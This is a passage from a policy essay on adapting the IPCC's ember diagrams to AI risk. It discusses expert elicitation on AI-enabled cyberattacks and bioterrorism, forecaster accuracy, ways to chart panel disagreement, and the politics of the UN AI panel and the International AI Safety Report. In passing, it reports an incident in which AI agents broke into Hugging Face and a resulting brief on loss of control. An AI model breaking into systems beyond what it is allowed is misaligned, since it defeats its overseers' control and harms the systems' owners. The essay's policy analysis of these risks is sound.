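Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parts for one type of attack, over two rounds with a discussion between them. For each part, they judged what would happen if AI could solve standard hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains that experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The IPCC's land panel used a similar method.

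The experts' estimates of the chance of success varied much less than their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their estimates also varied more for harder tasks, much as confidence tends to fall towards the top of a climate ember.

When experts estimate harm by multiplying several factors, their disagreements multiply too. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each three times another's, the first expert's total will be 27 times the second's, even if they agree on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that the benefit of splitting up the harm is that experts can find out exactly where they disagree. An ember panel could use the same split before it debates colours.

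Smaller exercises give similar results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza rose by 10 percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

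The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues had a much larger panel, with 214 experts completing all three rounds, but it did not use a capability scale. The typical expert expected "substantial" harm, the middle of five levels, from most risks. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and this disagreement was wider for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than for crimes that already happen.

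| Study | Who answered | Scale | Median yearly risk | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Tests of biological skill | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% | Similar medians for the two groups |
| Parry and colleagues | 77 experts and superforecasters | Share of novices who succeed in a laboratory | 0.3%, rising to 1.3% | Middle half from 0.005% to 1%, narrower after the trial |
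| Murray and colleagues | 9 cybersecurity experts | Difficulty of hacking tasks solved | Not meant for decisions | Grows with difficulty |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk experts | None | Not asked | Widest on catastrophe |

### Could better forecasters count for more?

Cooke's weighting of experts by their test scores may suit AI better than climate, because anyone can check many AI forecasts within a year. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

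The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. For example, most people in the biology study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

These errors are about dates. They are a good reason to distrust an expert who says that the line for the present day won't reach red for ten years, but they don't show that experts put red too high on the scale. Forecasters expected too little from AI on tests but too much from it in the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The results were 6.6% (five people) and 5.2% (four people). The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may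 not describe newer ones.

Errors in forecast dates can affect the colours indirectly. An expert might place red at a high capability because they assume hospitals will have ten more years to improve their security. If the capability arrives in one year, that judgement no longer holds. This is another reason for the chart to list the defences the experts assumed.

Experts' conditional answers may also be too unstable to set an ember's colours. The experts in the biology study said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed people some months later, the median was still 0.3%. The respondents and the wording were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, if conditional answers reliably predicted people's estimates once the condition was met, the second number should have been much closer to the first.

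Parry and colleagues also provide a rough test of weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, mostly about the trial, and selected the most accurate fifth. These 15 people gave a slightly lower median outbreak risk, 0.18% instead of 0.3%. Most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of about 70-fold instead of 200-fold.

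It also removed the virologists, who had made the worst predictions, with a median of 40% for novices using AI. The 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Perhaps people who find laboratory work easy misjudge how beginners cope, in which case their estimates should count for less on that question. But they may know better than anyone which step in making a virus would stop an attacker. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can judge how a capability leads to harm, and notes that few people know both AI and a field such as virology or cybersecurity. A panel could weight experts' estimates of what AI can do by their scores on test questions, and leave their judgements of severity unweighted.

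Some researchers hope to fill the gap with simulated experts, AI models that answer in the role of a specialist. When Murray and colleagues tried this, the models' answers about probabilities were close to the human ones, but on quantities they often predicted much smaller increases. The models were also less uncertain than people, especially about more capable AI, so a chart based on them would look most confident where the human experts agreed least.

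### Drawing a divided panel

A single agreed band can hide disagreement on a panel, and an invented panel of ten shows how much it matters how the band is drawn. Each member names the task length, on the previous section's cyber horizon, at which the risk turns from yellow to red. For simplicity, each expects a sharp change.

Like the two experts in the previous section's example, the panel is split over whether ordinary defences make much difference. Six think they don't, and answer 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 4 hours. Four think they do, and answer 20, 30, 40 and 60 hours. The median is 3.5 hours. For a model with a horizon of 10 hours, a minister would see one of the following:

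| Drawing | Colour at 10 hours | What the minister would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | Red | The experts think the risk is high |
| One band from 1 to 60 hours | Orange | The risk is between moderate and high |
| One ember for each camp | Red on one, yellow on the other | The experts are evenly split |
| One hatched band with a dot for each expert | None, with six dots below and four above | Six of the ten think the risk is high |

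The wide band is the most misleading, although it looks the most cautious. Nobody on the panel thinks the risk at 10 hours is orange. In the IPCC's diagram a blend of colours means harm builds up gradually, but here it would mean people disagree about whether there is any harm.

Separate embers show the split, but they make a group of four experts look as large as a group of six. They also let each side cite its own ember, and double the number of columns in a chart that already has two for each risk. Dots show how many experts are on each side and take up little room, but readers may treat them as votes, and the count depends on whom the organisers invited. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

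An average can also hide disagreement. The Delphi survey's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is a mean, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. At most about 120 people rated that risk, so an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, more than the mean. Some of them must therefore have put the chance at around half or higher. The published distributions are averages across experts too, so they don't show whether the other estimates were spread out or clustered near zero.

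Researchers have already plotted individual experts' ranges. A figure in the full bioterrorism report shows the author's range beside those of the reviewers. The land panel's organisers plotted every member's answers between rounds. An AI panel that worked the same way would already have such a plot and would only have to publish it.

Separate embers are worth the extra space when the panel can identify the assumption its members disagree about. In the invented case, one ember could be labelled "if ordinary defences fail" and the other "if ordinary defences hold", and tests on defended networks could later show which to keep. When answers are scattered and don't form distinct camps, dots beside a hatched band are more accurate.

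## Would governments accept such a chart for AI?

No body that reports on AI needs governments to approve its text. The two that could most plausibly publish a chart coloured by expert judgement are the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025, and scientists decide the final text of both. But governments can easily ignore a chart they never approved, and in 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, declined to back the report and voted against the panel.

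### Who writes and who has the last word

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing it. The chair picks the writers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. Each participating government nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel's members can't agree on a point, the chair decides, and those who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

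Those rules covered only the first report, but the arrangement for 2026 was similar. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers had full discretion over the content and the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". Britain keeps some practical influence because its AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat.

The United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader mandate. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The UN Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It writes a yearly report that should be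 "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on single topics.

Governments therefore decide who sits on the panel, but not what it writes. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments wanted this independence, though to varying degrees. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

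The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution has none, and the UN panel has to write its own. At the IPCC, all the member governments meet to set the rules. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

| | IPCC summary for policymakers | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
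|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | IPCC bureaus, from nominations by governments and others | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| What governments can do to the text | Change or delete any line | Comment on drafts through their nominees | Give their views in meetings with the co-chairs, up to twice a year |
| Who has the last word | Governments, by consensus | The chair | The panel |
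| How a dissenting government can respond | Block the passage | Ask for a footnote | No set procedure |

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya, the European Union and others launched a network of government AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The institutes run joint tests and compare their methods, so the network could help settle what goes on a chart's scale, but it wasn't set up to judge how serious each risk is.

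The choice of publisher would affect which columns the chart has. The 2026 Safety Report leaves out topics that the 2025 edition included, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The UN panel's first report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which could cause trouble even for a civilian chart. A column on cyberattacks would have to include attacks by state-linked groups, and a government that disliked the column could argue that it fell outside the mandate. American delegates made a similar argument in Valencia in 2007.

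### What approval is worth

When governments approve a report line by line, they commit themselves to its findings, but a few of them can get a finding removed, as happened to the embers in 2007. Independent authors can keep the finding, but their report doesn't commit governments to anything. The IPCC's record suggests that the commitment is fairly weak. Four of the governments that approved the 2018 summary on 1.5 °C refused to "welcome" the report two months later. Approval did have some lasting value, because negotiators can reuse wording that every government has already accepted. The governments' 2023 decision in Dubai, for example, cites IPCC findings on emissions.

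The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* shows how independent authorship can protect a report when a government withholds its support. A 2024 UK government notice lists 30 countries on the report's advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated members. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, France and Japan, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason. They may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States also left the World Health Organization in January.

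Whatever the reason, the writers could publish without American consent, which the IPCC's procedure would have required.

Backing the Safety Report also commits a country to very little. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Members of its advisory panel are supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's list of members, but no government has to act on them.

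The vote on the UN panel's members gives a rough idea of how an approval rule would work for AI. The General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian member.

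| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 117 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as in the IPCC | No objections | Fails |
| Two-thirds of votes for or against | 80 of 119 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all 193 UN members | 129 | Fails, because 72 countries didn't vote |

The countries were voting on 40 names, which has few consequences for a government. They might divide quite differently over whether AI-assisted cyberattacks are already a high risk, and some of the 117 might switch sides.

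### What governments did with the findings

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report's central warning, as summarised on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September the panel published its first single-topic brief, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel concluded that stopping this incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as they become more capable.

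There is little sign so far that these findings changed what governments did. In late September six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which has no formal enforcement. In October France failed to get the G7 group of rich democracies to agree on a working group for testing advanced models and sharing information about incidents. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported from a summit in Barbados.

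Five months is a short time to judge by, since governments adopted the climate convention two years after the IPCC finished its first report in 1990. Some officials may also have used the AI panel's work without citing it. But the panel's rules don't require governments even to reply to its reports, and they wouldn't have to reply to a chart in the next one either.

### The American objections

American officials raised several objections in 2026 to shared work on AI risk, and a chart could address only some of them. At the UN, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. She also warned against giving authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's members weren't chosen transparently, as Newsday reported.

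The G7 talks suggest that publishing the chart somewhere else wouldn't help much. The G7 isn't part of the UN and has no authoritarian members, but the United States still wouldn't join the other six in a statement. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), an anonymous White House official called the proposal vague and said it risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The French minister who led the talks told her country's senate that the United States had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment.

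Even given that last reason, an American panel could draw a chart that an American government would accept, perhaps with different columns, as in Gary Yohe's 2010 version of the embers.

Some American officials also object to organising policy around risk at all. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", as reported in Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition. In June another official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Officials who think this way would probably be less receptive to a chart borrowed from climate policy, and better evidence or clearer definitions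 wouldn't change that.

Calling an AI chart "speculative" raises a fair scientific question about the upper part of any ember, which covers levels no model has yet reached. A panel assessing those levels would have no equivalent of the past climates that climate scientists can study.

### Other likely objectors

China has been more welcoming. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Donald Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China voted for the UN panel and asked it to treat help for less advanced countries as a "core issue".

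A government can support a panel and still dispute its findings. At the IPCC's 2007 meeting in Brussels, China fought over a single confidence level. China might also object to an AI chart with separate embers for weak and strong safeguards. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and the chart would have to show how far those models undermine strong safeguards. China's objection is a guess, since no Chinese official seems to have commented on such a chart.

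Poorer countries may worry more about losing access to AI than about its dangers. At the UN, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI. They have some reason to worry about access, since in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. If the ember for strong safeguards stays yellow because only vetted users can reach the best models, these countries could see it as an argument for keeping those models from them.

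The climate embers won support more easily from poor and vulnerable countries. Stephen Schneider recalled that small island states had demanded the diagram in 2007 because it showed a danger they faced and had done little to cause. Developing countries would have a similar reason to support an AI chart only if some of its columns showed harms that fall on them. The chart would also need to state who counts as a vetted user.

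Developers would have a commercial reason to object. The colours of an AI chart wouldn't identify a company, just as the climate embers don't identify a country. But the line for the present day would mark the best current model, and readers would know which company made it.

A company that has rated its own model Critical for cyberattacks couldn't easily argue that the cyberattack column should be white, though it could fairly reply that the rating measures capability, not harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all listed as reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report, so they could make such points but would have no veto.

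Developers and governments would both fight harder over the colours if rules depended on them. Emmanuel Macron told the summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept a set of security principles, signed by 18 heads of state and government, before they can sell in a market. If a country made access depend on a chart's colours, the position of the line between yellow and red could be worth billions to a company. The IPCC avoids some of this pressure because no rule takes effect when an ember turns red.

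Scientists' objections differ. About 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in October asking for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI models capable of cyberattacks, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel already gives too much attention to catastrophic risk and too little to harm from existing systems. They point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers. They also object that its report plays down disagreement, with only a note that "no member endorses every point".

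A single colour would hide even more disagreement, unless the panel printed its members' separate answers beside it. The critics also asked for calibrated statements of confidence, which confidence marks like those on the embers diagram would provide.

Critics have also questioned the UN panel's independence from industry. Oweke counts four of its 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Tucker and colleagues found gaps in the panel's disclosures but say these are not evidence of capture. These complaints matter more for an AI chart than for the climate one because governments have approved the climate embers, while an independent panel has only its reputation to give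 a chart authority.

### Publishing in a journal first

An AI panel could first publish its chart in a journal, as happened with the embers diagram after it was left out of the IPCC's 2007 report and before it returned to later ones. No government could block publication, and reviewers would test the method. The UN panel could then treat the chart as existing research, which it has a mandate to assess.

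The main drawback of peer review is the delay. At AISI's February doubling rate, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow more than 30-fold in two years, so the present-day line could be far beyond the chart's range by publication. Journals might also reject the chart as too subjective, as happened twice to the climate version. The Safety Report's rules allow its writers to cite high-quality work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so a research group could post a chart publicly and the next edition could discuss it within months.

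### Approved words, unapproved colours

Governments could approve the definitions and let scientists assign the colours. They would agree, for example, that red in the cyber column means at least $10 billion a year in extra damage, and a panel would then judge which capability would cause that much. Guterres made a similar request in Barbados for "comparable assessments and common terminology", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

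Governments would have to settle the definitions before the panel starts judging, and experts would have to keep their estimates private until then. Otherwise, a government that knows where the panel will put red with a $10 billion threshold could insist on $100 billion to keep its own companies' models in the yellow. Keeping estimates private is harder for AI than for climate, because many of the experts publish their own forecasts.

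Another compromise is to let governments comment on the finished chart but not remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended that an advisory council review the UN panel's annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. The final resolution does not include this council, but the Safety Report's rules already allow footnotes.

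If three of the 29 countries' nominees thought the cyber ember turned red too early, they could hold up the whole chart under the IPCC's rules. With footnotes, the chart would be published with their three objections below it, and readers could see who objected and why. Publication would not mean that the other 26 governments had endorsed the colours, because their nominees only give technical advice. A chart with a footnote under every ember would be hard to read, though it might show the disagreement accurately.

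### One risk at a time

The UN panel's September brief suggests that a chart for a single risk is possible. The panel published it less than three months after the Hugging Face incident, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The panel limited the brief to loss of control and separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict severe loss of control, but it didn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. On a chart, the panel could colour the part the evidence covers and hatch the rest.

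Cyberattacks would make a better first column because they have the best scale and a growing record of real cases. In their October letter, the scientists ask for a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. This would give a panel much better evidence for the lower part of the ember. A single column would need fewer experts and wouldn't have to wait for agreement on how to compare cyberattacks with job losses.

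However, a single column can't show how one risk compares with another, and choosing one risk would suggest that it matters most. Developing countries that want the panel to focus on access might see a chart about hacking as a priority of rich countries. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke notes, and this one came out as an "advance unedited version". The colours would need more review than that, because readers may remember them after they have forgotten the text.

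The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue during its 82nd session, later that year or in 2028. Governments can't delete a chart from the report, but they could end the panel. The vote in February suggests that most of them want to keep the panel, and a chart that only the United States disliked would probably not change that. If China and the Group of 77 also objected, the panel would be much more likely to be ended.
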